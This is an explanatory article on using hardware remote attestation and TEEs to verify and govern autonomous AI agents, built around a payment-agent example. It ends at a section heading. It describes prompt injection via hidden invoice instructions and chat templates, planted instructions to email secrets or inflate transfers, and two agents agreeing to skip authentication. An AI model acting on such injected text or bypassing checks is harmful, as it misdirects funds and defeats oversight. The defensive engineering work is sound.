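# Remote attestation for governing the lifecycle of autonomous AI agents

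## What is remote attestation, and why apply it to AI agents?

Remote attestation lets a machine give a distant party checkable information about its own hardware and software. A protected component records what the machine has loaded and signs that record. The distant party compares it with the record an approved machine would produce. Network operators use remote attestation to check that a router started with genuine firmware, and a device maker can use it to release a machine-learning model only to devices in a known state. The common vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body for internet protocols.

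An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a multi-step task by calling tools, such as a database or a payment service, with little human intervention between steps. An agent may hold credentials for a bank account or a production system, so whoever grants it access has good reason to ask which software is connecting.

### The self-report problem

Suppose a wholesaler hands its supplier payments to an AI agent. Each morning the agent reads the new invoices, compares them with purchase orders and delivery notes in the accounting database, and instructs the wholesaler's bank to pay the ones that match. The agent's program runs in a confidential virtual machine rented from a cloud provider, whose software cannot read the machine's memory. The language model runs on a graphics processor (GPU) attached to the same machine. The bank has reviewed one version of the agent and will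 take instructions from it. That version limits each payment to 10,000 euros and holds the first payment to a new supplier until a person approves it. The wholesaler assures the bank that this version is now running, and the bank wants to check.

Most operators would answer with logs. The agent's runtime, the program that runs its loop and calls its tools, records each action and the person or policy that authorised it, then signs the entry so that later tampering can be detected. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists six claims that operators commonly make, the first of which is the wholesaler's claim that the deployed agent is the documented one. To settle it, Zhao wants the model, tool definitions and controls identified in the run records to match the versions in force, and the claim to name whoever writes those records. A constructed example in the same work shows why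 it matters who writes them. An agent emails a document to an outside address, and its own log contains a user's confirmation, but a separate log kept by the server that issues permissions contains no permission for that email. Anyone who read only the agent's log would conclude that a person had properly approved it.

The wholesaler controls the software that writes all its logs. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes this problem as "the witness is also the suspect". A signature proves that some holder of the key produced the record, but not what kind of software held the key. If somebody swapped the model last night or switched off the payment ceiling, the entries can be well formed and correctly signed and still describe an agent that was not running. *Notarized Agents* (2026) adds that an operator with something to hide has an incentive to rewrite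 the traces, and can do so before the agent's owner sees them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit that rests on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". Engineers of network equipment face a similar problem, which *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) calls the "Lying Endpoint" problem, where malicious software takes over a device and also stops the device from reporting it.

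One remedy is to have another party write the record. *Notarized Agents* proposes a protocol in which the service that an agent calls signs a receipt for the call, using a key that neither the agent nor its operator holds. In the wholesaler's case, the bank would sign a receipt for every payment instruction. These receipts establish what the agent did to that service, but not which program did it. Attestation addresses this gap with evidence from hardware beneath the operator's software.

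Sokolov compares the agent's own log to a logbook that the crew writes, and attestation to a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The comparison slightly overstates what attestation covers, because a flight recorder runs for the whole flight, whereas most attestation evidence describes what a machine loaded when it started.

### From a hash to a signed quote

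The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length value called a hash (384 bits for SHA-384). Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A measurement is the hash of a component such as firmware, program code or model weights.

A computer loads many components as it starts, and each could tamper with what comes after it. Measured boot deals with this by a simple rule of order: every stage measures the next one before launching it. The firmware hashes the boot loader, the boot loader hashes the operating system's kernel, and the kernel hashes the programs it starts. The measurements go into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with a small set of registers. Software can't set these registers to a value of its choice. It can only extend them:

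new register value = H(old register value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Each value is computed from the one before it, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they load. If an intruder replaces the kernel, the boot loader hashes the altered kernel into the register before running it, and the kernel cannot remove that hash afterwards.

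A single register may combine thousands of measurements, so the machine also keeps a log that lists them. When a remote party requests it, the TPM signs the register values with an attestation key that never leaves the TPM, producing a signed statement called a quote. The recipient repeats the extensions using the log entries and checks that the results match the quote before examining individual entries. The log needs no signature because any edit to it would make the results differ from the quote.

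No earlier code exists to measure the chain's first piece of code, which Fedorkow and colleagues call the root of trust for measurement. If the first measurement it makes is unreliable, so is everything after it.

The recipient still needs an endorsement and reference values. A valid signature shows that some key signed the quote, but not that the key sits inside a genuine security component. The endorsement is usually a certificate in which the hardware maker vouches for the key and for the device's capabilities. Reference values are the measurements that approved components should produce, and the recipient needs them because a hash is meaningless without something to compare it with. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that computing the expected measurement in advance requires rebuilding every component byte for byte. If the compiler leaves a timestamp in a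 binary, the measurements won't match.

### One exchange, from evidence to decision

RFC 9334 divides remote attestation among several roles. The attester is the machine or environment that produces evidence about its own state. The verifier checks this evidence and issues a signed attestation result, which the relying party uses to decide whether to grant or refuse something. An endorser and a reference value provider supply the material the verifier compares the evidence against. One organisation may fill several roles, but the division serves no purpose if the operator fills all of them.

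In the invoice example, the attester is the confidential virtual machine and the relying party is the bank's payment service. An outside auditing firm could run the verifier. AMD, which makes the processor, is the endorser, and the software company that built the approved version of the agent provides the reference values. With the processor features that Asad and colleagues describe, an exchange could go as follows.

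1. The virtual machine starts and needs access to the payment service. It contacts the verifier, which sends it a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The virtual machine requests a report from a separate security controller on the processor chip. It may add 64 bytes of its own, and here it adds a hash of the nonce together with the public key of its network connection. The controller puts these bytes into the report beside the measurement of the virtual machine at launch, the firmware versions and settings such as whether debugging is off. Then it signs the whole.
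3. The virtual machine sends this report, the evidence, to the verifier.
4. The verifier obtains the certificate for that particular chip from AMD. It follows the chain of signatures up to AMD's root key, of which it keeps its own copy, and makes sure that AMD has not revoked the certificate. Then it checks the signature on the report.
5. So far the verifier knows only that genuine AMD hardware made the report. It now compares the contents with its policy: the launch measurement has to equal the reference value, the firmware has to be recent enough, debugging has to be off, and the 64 bytes have to match the nonce and the connection's key.
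6. The verifier signs an attestation result and returns it to the virtual machine, which presents it to the bank.
7. The bank checks the verifier's signature, applies a policy of its own, and opens or refuses access to the payment service.

The nonce in the second step prevents the operator from replaying an old report made when the machine was compliant, and the connection key prevents the operator from presenting a report from a different, compliant machine.

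Steps five and seven involve separate policies with separate owners. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system that the verifier assesses, from trust, a choice that the relying party makes about the system. In their example, a company that uses attestation to check laptops wants only the healthy laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. Likewise, the bank might receive a good result for a machine that belongs to a customer it has never heard of. Until an acceptable result arrives, the relying party treats the attester as non-compliant.

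Sokolov ran a small version of such an exchange on a single workstation. The set-up hashed an agent's action record together with a fresh nonce into a TPM quote, and one register held a stand-in for the model's measurement. An unaltered state with a fresh nonce passed. When Sokolov changed the model's stand-in, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched the reference. The wholesaler's logs could never reveal this case, in which a properly authorised action comes from a machine that is not what its operator claims. A replayed quote failed the nonce check, and a forged action record presented with a genuine quote also failed. The TPM was a software emulator and the model measurement a placeholder, so the experiment shows that the parts of the protocol work together but does not test the strength of any hardware.

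### The passport and background-check models

In the exchange above, the agent's virtual machine passes the verdict to the bank. Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model, because a citizen similarly applies once to an issuing agency and then shows the passport at any immigration desk. In the background-check model, the virtual machine sends its evidence to the bank. The bank forwards the evidence unread to the verifier and receives the verdict directly, much as an employer might call an applicant's former employers.

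The choice between the passport and the background check is mostly between speed and recency. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), an IETF draft, recommends the background check when the relying party wants the freshest possible evidence. The passport suits large numbers of requests and cases where the relying party can't reach the verifier. Its expiry date matters because the evidence behind it can become outdated while the holder is still using it. The background check reduces privacy, because the verifier learns which machine is dealing with which relying party, and when. If the bank used an outside verifier, that verifier would gradually build up a record of when the bank's customers made payments.

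A machine can use both models at once. The invoice agent could show a passport to the accounting database for routine reads, while the bank asks for a background check before moving money.

### What a TPM reports and what a TEE protects

A TPM depends on another component to supply its measurements, as RFC 9334 notes, because it doesn't inspect the machine itself. It also doesn't isolate anything. On an ordinary rented server, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read and write all of a virtual machine's memory. The cloud provider, or an intruder with the provider's privileges, could therefore copy the invoice agent's payment key from memory while the TPM continued to produce valid quotes.

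A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including the machine operator's software. The memory controller encrypts the protected memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and the hardware detects attempts to swap or replay the memory's contents. A relying party can use the TEE's attestation to learn what the hardware loaded and that the host can't easily interfere with it. In the AMD design that Asad and colleagues describe, the hypervisor can still stop a virtual machine at any time, which hurts reliability but could help anyone who later needs to halt an agent.

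Five hardware families recur in work on agents.

- **Intel SGX** isolates selected parts of a single application, which Intel calls enclaves. *EnclaveX* (2026) attributes its limited uptake to difficult development, poor software compatibility and loss of speed.
- **Intel TDX** isolates a whole virtual machine and, as *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) explains, removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base, the set of hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.
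- **AMD SEV-SNP** also isolates whole virtual machines. According to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), AMD announced the first version of the line in 2016 and in 2020 added the protection against remapped and replayed memory that gives SEV-SNP its name.
- **Arm CCA**, which Arm introduced in 2021, does the same for Arm processors with virtual machines that it calls realms. No production cloud offered it as of early 2026, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026).
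- **NVIDIA's confidential GPUs**, in the Hopper and Blackwell generations, extend the protection to the GPU's memory and encrypt its traffic with the processor. An agent needs this if its model runs on a GPU, since otherwise weights and prompts would leave the protected area at every step.

An enclave leaves less software to trust than a confidential virtual machine, which includes a complete operating system inside the trusted boundary, but the virtual machine can run existing programs without changes. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18 per cent of organisations already used these technologies in production and another 57 per cent were piloting or testing them. The survey covers all kinds of workload, of which agents are probably a small part.

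Remote attestation still requires trust. Sokolov observes that hardware attestation shifts that trust to the maker's endorsements and the verifier's independence. For SEV-SNP, according to Asad and colleagues, this includes trusting AMD's manufacturing, key handling and firmware, and trusting anyone with physical access to the running server not to attack it. Researchers have broken some of these assumptions on real chips.

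### An agent and its lifecycle

Engineers who design credentials treat an agent as a kind of workload, a running program that needs an identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), another IETF draft, describes a program that sends the available context to a language model and uses the model's output to select a tool. The program calls the tool, adds the result to the context and repeats the cycle until the task is done. The draft forbids giving the model access to the agent's credentials, so that a malicious document can't cause the model to disclose them. In the invoice example, the program holds the payment key and the model only proposes payments.

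The word "agent" can refer to several things with different lifespans. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the model, which stays the same until somebody retrains it, from the configured agent, which consists of settings such as a system prompt and tool permissions. Each running copy is a workload with its own identity, which is separate from the authority that a person or company has lent it. One configured agent may run as thousands of workloads at once. If somebody removes the 10,000-euro ceiling from the wholesaler's prompt, the agent is no longer the approved one, even though the model hasn't changed. How engineers build the agent determines how much of it hardware can measure.

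An agent's life has seven stages at which somebody might want proof of its state:

- **Registration.** The wholesaler gives the invoice agent an identifier, names a responsible person and records the version that the bank approved.
- **Launch.** The virtual machine starts, the program loads the model, and the agent asks for its first credentials.
- **Operation.** The agent reads invoices and pays suppliers.
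- **Change.** Somebody updates the model, the prompt, a tool or the payment rules.
- **Delegation.** The agent passes part of the work, and some of its authority, to another agent, for instance one that checks suppliers' bank details.
- **Suspension.** The wholesaler or the bank withdraws the agent's authority for a time, perhaps after an odd payment.
- **Retirement.** The wholesaler shuts the agent down for good and cancels its keys, while the records of what it did remain.

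### Why credentials alone do not suffice

A credential is a key, certificate or token with which a program proves its identity to a service. The service confirms that the program holds the private key belonging to a certain name, but does not check the condition of the software that holds the key. Mihalcea's draft points out that a compromised machine can still present its ordinary web certificate, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent's identity does not by itself establish that it is running the code it claims to run. If an intruder alters the invoice agent's program so that it replaces suppliers' account numbers, the payment key stays the same and the bank's check still succeeds.

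Common practice falls short of even this. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, and 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys. The bank can't tell from a shared key which agent is calling, let alone what state it is in.

Kasselman and colleagues want agents to hold short-lived credentials, with the agent and its environment checked each time a credential is issued or renewed. These checks can use evidence from a TEE, configuration data, or the operator's own assertions. The draft prescribes no particular method, although Kasselman and colleagues expect riskier deployments to combine several independent signals. A deployment could therefore follow the draft and still rely on the operator's assertions alone. An IETF working group has adopted the work, and by September 2026 a successor had replaced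 the original draft, so the text may still change.

Attestation can't replace credentials either. A thief who copied the wholesaler's virtual machine image and started it on another AMD server would get the same launch measurement. Mihalcea therefore asks for both a credential to show who is calling and evidence to show what is calling, with the evidence tied to the specific connection. In one of the draft's use cases, which is similar to the invoice agent, an AI agent must present fresh evidence of its capabilities, policy settings and permissions before it initiates a payment over an already open connection.

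## What can hardware measure about an AI agent?

A bank may want proof of an agent's capabilities, policy settings and permissions, but a processor can only hash bytes as they are loaded into memory. How much of the agent can be attested therefore depends on which parts consist of fixed bytes, when they load, and whether anyone can state their correct hash in advance.

### What the launch measurement leaves out

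On AMD's processors, the security controller builds the launch measurement one page of memory at a time:

new measurement = SHA-384(old measurement ‖ hash of the page ‖ address ‖ page type ‖ permissions)

According to Asad and colleagues, these pages typically hold the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, a small start-up file system, the kernel's command line and the processor's initial state. The measurement is then final, so it doesn't cover disks the machine mounts afterwards, code it downloads, or anything that changes while it runs.

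Most of what makes the wholesaler's program an invoice agent is loaded after the launch measurement. Once the virtual machine has booted, it reads gigabytes of model weights from a disk, the system prompt from a configuration file and the list of tools from a server. If somebody replaced the model on the disk, the launch measurement would not change.

Engineers can extend the chain of measurements past the launch. The simplest way is to put small components into the start-up file system, which the launch measurement covers. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes two others. Linux can hash files as programs open them and record the hashes using a log and a protected register, as in measured boot. If the agent runs in a container (a program packaged with its dependencies), the hardware report can include the hash of a policy that lists the permitted container images. An engine inside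 the virtual machine then rejects any policy with a different hash and any image the policy doesn't list. The virtual machine can also write a document describing its other components and put the document's hash in the report's 64 free bytes.

With each of these methods, a hash of the system prompt is only as reliable as the kernel and runtime that computed it, so a verifier has to check those first. The simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which doesn't use attestation hardware, compares the agent's model, tool code and prompt hash with approved values before the agent runs. This is the right comparison, but ordinary software makes it in the same process and signs nothing, so a remote party would have to trust the operator's report of the outcome.

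### An agent, part by part

| Part | Can anyone hash it? | When the hash goes out of date | Who could supply the reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Yes, at launch | At each firmware update | The firmware's builder, or anyone who can rebuild it |
| Operating system | Yes: the kernel at launch, other files as they load | At each patch | The distributor, or anyone who can rebuild it |
| Runtime | Yes, at launch or on loading | At each release or library update | The software company |
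| Weights | Yes, on loading | After retraining, fine-tuning or compression | The model's developer |
| Adapters | Yes, on loading | At each new version or swap | Whoever trained the adapter |
| System prompt | Yes, when the runtime reads it | At any edit, even a comma | The deployer, with the relying party's approval |
| Tools | Local code and descriptions only | Whenever the tool's owner changes it | The tool's developer |
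| Policy | Yes | At any change of rule | The operator or the relying party |
| Memory | A snapshot only | At every write | Nobody, in advance |
| Live context | A snapshot only | At every step | Nobody, in advance |

The lower layers can change without the agent's owner doing anything, even though they look easy to measure because firmware and kernels are fixed files with known makers. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) ran language models in confidential virtual machines on Google Cloud and had a verifier check the boot log before releasing a decryption key. Before one of their runs, an automatic update altered three entries in the boot loader. Intel's status check still rated the platform as up to date, but the log no longer matched the reference values, so the verifier withheld the key. This was the correct response, but it would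 have kept a production agent offline until somebody approved the new values.

### Weights and adapters

A file of weights is large but fixed, so it suits hashing well. The difficulty is deciding which file to hash, because operators often quantise a model (store its weights with fewer bits to save memory), and the quantised file has a different hash from the one the developer published. *Attestable Audits* (2025) deals with this by quantising the model inside a TEE and attesting to both hashes together, so a verifier can trace the smaller model back to the original.

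Hashing gigabytes of weights takes time, so systems tend to do it once. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights at start-up and reuses the result for every later answer. The hash identifies the weights as they were when loaded, and the TEE's isolation has to keep them unchanged from then on. If a program checks the weights file on disk and the inference library then opens it again, an attacker who controls the storage can swap the file between the two steps. Li and colleagues prevent this by hashing the bytes after they are in protected memory and passing those same bytes to the library.

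They also found a way for a correct hash to mislead. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a general model. In the common LoRA design, each adapted layer computes

output = W₀h + λB(Ah)

where h is the layer's input, W₀ the original weights, A and B the adapter's two small matrices, and λ a scale factor. If λ is zero, the second term vanishes. The adapter is then present in memory, with the right hash, and has no effect. When Li and colleagues set λ to zero in two models, the outputs matched those of the models with the adapter disabled, token for token. Suppose the wholesaler had trained an adapter to recognise fraudulent invoices. The bank would need evidence of the scale setting as well as the adapter's hash.

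Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its reference hash, but for a proprietary model the developer supplies the hash, and the verifier has no independent value to compare it with. The verifier can confirm, in Imamura's words, that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE", but must trust the developer for everything else.

### Prompts, tools and the agent manifest

An agent manifest collects the hashes of the approved model, prompt, tools and policies into one document, so that a relying party can approve the combination. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a manifest with six entries: the model with its tokenizer (the component that splits text into units), the system prompt, the tool specifications, the retrieval sources, the software dependencies and the code that edits the model's output. They then tampered with one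 component at a time and tested two ways of detecting the change on 7,560 scored examples. A language model that judged only the agent's answers accepted 94.1 per cent of the outputs from tampered agents, while comparing hashes detected every tampered agent.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because each tampering changed something that the manifest listed. Su and colleagues also changed things it didn't list. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, altered a third of the outputs. Hiding an instruction in the chat template, the text that the runtime wraps around each message, altered 77.5 per cent. Both changes passed the manifest check. Rewording the system prompt without changing its meaning failed the check, even though every decision stayed the same. A manifest detects changes only to the parts it lists, and it doesn't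 distinguish harmless edits from malicious ones. These tests used a software manifest with no hardware protecting the hashes, so the results concern what a manifest covers, not whether an operator could forge it.

The choice of entries is therefore a security decision, and the operator shouldn't make it alone. The wholesaler writes its own prompt, so if it also supplied the reference value, it would be approving its own work. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for a public agency in the same position. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest of the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and runtime, and publishes the manifest in a log that anyone can inspect. The agency can still choose a bad prompt, but it can't later claim it approved a different one. The bank could also sign the invoice agent's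 manifest.

Tools need an explicit entry because agents can pick up new ones while running. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes that an agent in a TEE "can still silently acquire tools" without failing attestation, since the program that fetches them is the approved program. *Who Governs the Machine?* suggests fixing the set of tools when the agent starts and including it in the measurement. The evidence could then show that the agent has only these tools for the session. This would suit the invoice agent, which needs a handful of tools every day, better than a research assistant that looks for new ones as it works.

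### Models and tools that run elsewhere

Many agents contain no model. Their program sends each prompt to a model provider over the internet and acts on the reply. Measuring the program shows which address it contacts and which model name it requests. The provider decides what runs under that name and can change it at any time without changing anything on the agent's machine.

A provider that ran the model in a TEE could supply its own evidence. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* assumes that hosted models usually run without a TEE and offers two substitutes. An auditor can rerun the declared model on recorded inputs and compare the outputs, which requires access to the model and reproducible outputs. Alternatively, the provider can produce a cryptographic proof of the whole computation, which needs no special hardware. Otsuka and colleagues describe another approach, SVIP, which derives an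 identity signal from the model's internal states to show that a specific model produced a specific output.

A relying party might instead identify the model from its answers. Su and colleagues tested this with 40 probing questions and picked the right model out of three 76.7 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent for guessing. Even a model less than a quarter of the original's size gave byte-for-byte the same answer on 37.5 per cent of the probes. A bank could treat the result of such a test as grounds for suspicion, but it would be a weak basis for releasing money.

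Remote tools raise the same problem. The invoice agent's manifest can include a description of an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details, but the service's code runs on somebody else's computer. The service's operator could attest that code separately. Forough and colleagues note that even a tool with a verified identity can return harmful instructions.

### Memory and live context

An agent's memory includes its conversation history and the records it keeps between sessions. Its live context is the text the model processes at a given step. A program can hash either quickly, but nobody can publish reference values for them in advance because their contents depend on inputs the agent hasn't yet received, such as tomorrow's invoices.

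A hash can still serve as a record. *Trusted Model Environment* commits to the inputs before the model runs, then signs a statement linking the model, inputs, system prompt and output. With a similar record, the bank could establish after a disputed payment exactly which invoice the agent had read, though it could not have used the hash to reject the invoice beforehand.

This gap is especially serious for agents. In ordinary software, the code determines how data is processed. Forough and colleagues observe that in an agent, the language model chooses which tools to call based on whatever text it has just read. An invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a different account can redirect the agent while its firmware, weights, prompt and tools all still match their approved hashes.

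### Joining CPU and GPU evidence

When the model runs on a GPU, the weights and prompts are on a device that the CPU's launch measurement doesn't cover most of the time. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs therefore produce a separate report. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the GPU derives its signing key from measurements of its firmware and a secret fused into the chip. The report identifies the firmware and driver versions, and the verifier compares the report's measurements with a list of allowed values. The report doesn't identify the model that the GPU is running, so software on the CPU side still has to provide the hash of the weights.

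Valid reports from a CPU and a GPU don't prove that the two devices are working together. A dishonest operator could present the report of a genuine GPU in one rack while the virtual machine sends its prompts to an unprotected GPU in another. Designers prevent this by making one report contain the other. In *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, a GPU in confidential mode must be paired with a confidential CPU, and the machine's combined report includes the GPU's evidence. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* nests NVIDIA's report in the user-data field of Intel's quote. Because that field holds only 64 bytes, it has to carry a hash of NVIDIA's report instead of the full report.

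A confidential GPU can encrypt its links to other GPUs as well as its traffic with the CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of attestation is verified.

Li and colleagues ran everything on the CPU, so they needed evidence from only one manufacturer. Their 8-billion-parameter model took 15.1 seconds on average to generate a reply, compared with 0.41 seconds on a confidential NVIDIA H20 GPU. An agent that calls its model dozens of times per task will usually need the GPU, and therefore evidence from both the CPU and the GPU.

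### A proposed format for the evidence

Verifiers from different companies need a common way to read all these hashes. The IETF already has a general format for signed attestation claims, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT). Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose 13 additional claims for agents, two of them for telecoms networks. The claims fall into groups that deserve different amounts of trust:

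- **Hashes.** One covers the model's weights and architecture, one its computational graph, and one the policy on what inputs the agent may process. A verifier can compare each with a reference value.
- **Software list.** A link, hash or short extract identifies the libraries that the agent depends on, which the verifier can check against databases of known flaws.
- **Declarations.** These are the model's name, the training dataset's identifier and region, a privacy parameter used in training, the data-retention policy, the owner, the agent's capabilities, the interfaces it may call and the types of network service it may configure.

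A signature on a declaration shows who made it, but if the token states that the agent keeps data for 24 hours, no measurement confirms this. The profile includes no hash of the system prompt or the tools, although Messous and colleagues mention both as possible future targets. They recommend hashing the stored model file rather than the weights in memory because the result is easier to reproduce. However, this hash doesn't show that the same bytes reach the inference engine unless the loader guarantees it. Li and colleagues closed this gap.

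The profile's most useful feature for complex agents is that tokens can be nested. A token for the hardware can contain one for the TEE, which contains one for the agent, which contains one for each of its models, and each owner can sign its own layer. A lead verifier passes the layers to specialist verifiers that hold the relevant keys. If one layer fails, the whole token fails, unless the deployment's policy explicitly allows partial trust. The token identifies a model behind an outside interface only by name, and the verifier matches that name against an endorsement from the provider.

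The profile is an individual draft not adopted by a working group, so it has no formal standing as a standard. The second version, dated 23 February 2026, was set to expire on 27 August 2026.

### Omega: a platform that measures agents separately

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) presents Omega, the most complete attempt to put these pieces together for agents, built on AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Omega runs many agents inside a single confidential virtual machine and isolates them from one another there. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be the obvious approach, but each machine took about 18 seconds to boot, and AMD's design allows only about 500 of them on one server.

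Omega's threat model assumes an attacker who controls the cloud's hypervisor, host operating system, network, storage and scheduling, and who may also exploit weaknesses in how models behave. Omega treats models, adapters, tools and other agents as untrusted until it has measured them. It then assumes that they behave according to their measurements, and does not handle components compromised later. It trusts the AMD and NVIDIA hardware and its own runtime, and excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing and similar signals) and denial of service.

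AMD's processors can divide the inside of a virtual machine into privilege levels, and the design uses three:

- **Level 0**, the most privileged, holds a small trusted monitor. It runs a virtual TPM and controls which memory the other levels can reach.
- **Level 1** holds the agent platform and the orchestrator, which start agents, handle storage and the GPU, and enforce policy.
- **Level 2** holds the agents and the language model service, each in its own sandbox. An agent has no direct access to the network and must ask level 1 to send anything.

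#### Differential attestation

Attesting everything for every request would be slow. In the tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while attesting a request's input and output took about 0.2 seconds. Omega therefore attests what stays fixed separately from what changes.

1. At start-up, the hardware measures the trusted monitor. Each later layer goes into the virtual TPM as it loads, and the boot stops if a measurement doesn't match. The platform also checks the GPU.
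2. A user sends a nonce. The AMD report comes back containing the nonce, the hash of the GPU's report and the hash of a fresh public key. The user checks it all and sets up an encrypted channel. This happens once.
3. When an application runs for the first time, Omega fetches its code, model, adapters and policy from a registry, measures each and keeps the results in protected memory.
4. For each request, Omega hashes only the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored measurements and a new nonce, and returns a report with the answer.

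The user of an invoice agent on Omega would receive each result with evidence of the model, adapter, policy and input used to produce it. The report is new, but the model's hash in it may have been computed days earlier, and is reliable only if the isolation between levels has held since then.

Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. They proved that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result with the requested configuration. The proof assumes that the hardware reports and the channel to the registry are sound.

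#### The policy engine

Measurements don't restrain an agent, so Omega adds rules that it enforces outside the agent's sandbox. Every tool call and every message to another agent passes through an engine at level 1, which forwards or rejects it. A rule can refer to the destination, the function, the values of its arguments and the number of earlier calls, and can require a person's consent. In this language, the bank's two conditions for the invoice agent could look roughly like this:

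allow_payment :- functionIs("pay") ∧ le(argVal(amount), 10000) ∧ (isInList(argVal(supplier), known_suppliers) ∨ userAllows("pay"))

The model never interprets the rule, which matters because models can treat rules as negotiable. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents, instructed to authenticate each other, agreed to skip half of the process.

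To test the engine, Bodea and colleagues adapted MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They planted malicious instructions in the agent's context, such as emailing a secret file to a stranger or adding 1,000 to a money transfer. The five kinds of attack succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of attempts without a policy and in none with one, though Omega relies on a person to notice the wrong amount in the altered transfer and refuse it. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5 per cent of the time a call to the model takes.

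The same team wrote the attacks and the policies, designed each policy with its attack in mind, and used mock tools. The test shows that the engine reliably enforces a good rule, but not that a wholesaler would think of the right rule before an attack. Blocking an attack also doesn't restore the agent's normal accuracy. The strongest of the three models chose the correct tool call for 99 per cent of prompts in normal use, 71.2 per cent with a poisoned context, and 81 per cent when the policy was also switched on. The smallest model's figures were 76, 18.3 and 27.3 per cent.

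#### Speed, density and a missing part

Starting an agent on Omega took about a tenth of a second, 181 times faster than booting a confidential virtual machine. Memory use fell by a factor of more than ten. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, each turn took 5 to 20 per cent less time than with one confidential virtual machine per agent, and on average 36 per cent more than in ordinary containers without hardware protection. These task times exclude the time spent computing measurements.

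The prototype did not include the isolation between privilege levels, and the tests also ran without the measured boot. Bodea and colleagues estimated from a separate small benchmark that switching between levels would add at most 0.03 per cent to the running time. That may well be right, but it concerns only speed. Omega's guarantees depend on a hostile agent at level 2 being unable to reach the policy engine at level 1, which these experiments have not shown.

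### Capability attestation

Some designers also want attestation to prove what an agent can do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes an agent's "capability bounds" and permissions among the things attestation should let a counterparty verify. Huang (2025), in *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, calls this capability attestation and proposes a token that lists the agent's planning methods, models, tools and constraints, with optional endorsements from a certifying body. The proposal was another individual draft, and it expired in December 2025 without a second version.

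"What an agent can do" covers both what it is permitted to do and what it is able to do. Attestation can help a good deal in verifying permissions. If the bank can read the invoice agent's policy, match its hash to the evidence and confirm that a measured engine enforces it, the bank has reason to believe that the agent can't send it a payment instruction above 10,000 euros.

A hash can't measure an agent's abilities, because it identifies a file without describing it. Two equally skilled models have unrelated hashes, and you can't tell from a changed hash whether someone fixed a typo or inserted a back door. Abilities also depend on how components are combined. *Who Governs the Machine?* gives the example of an agent that combines several legitimate, individually attested tools to smuggle out data, which no report on any one tool would reveal.

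Huang's token lists an agent's abilities in words, but an entry such as "code_exec" under tool use is only a declaration. If someone endorses the entry, its reliability depends on what the endorser tested. The draft also provides for a live challenge, in which the agent demonstrates an ability on request. This can show that the agent has the ability. But a bank deciding whether to give an agent access to its payment system is usually more worried about abilities the agent shouldn't have, and no finite set of challenges can rule those out.

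The hash is more promising as a label that connects a running program to tests of that program. In Imamura's *Attestable Audit*, one TEE builds a program from secret source code and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the finished program. Another TEE runs agreed tests on the same source and signs the results. A verifier who sees the program's hash in live evidence can follow the links to the test results without seeing the code. Model weights aren't compiled from source, so the tests would run on the weights directly. The prototype ran only one security scanner on a Python script inside an Intel SGX enclave. A developer could also run many tests and publish only the favorable results, so Imamura advises relying parties to specify in advance which tests they require.

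## How does a short-lived attestation result become permission to act?

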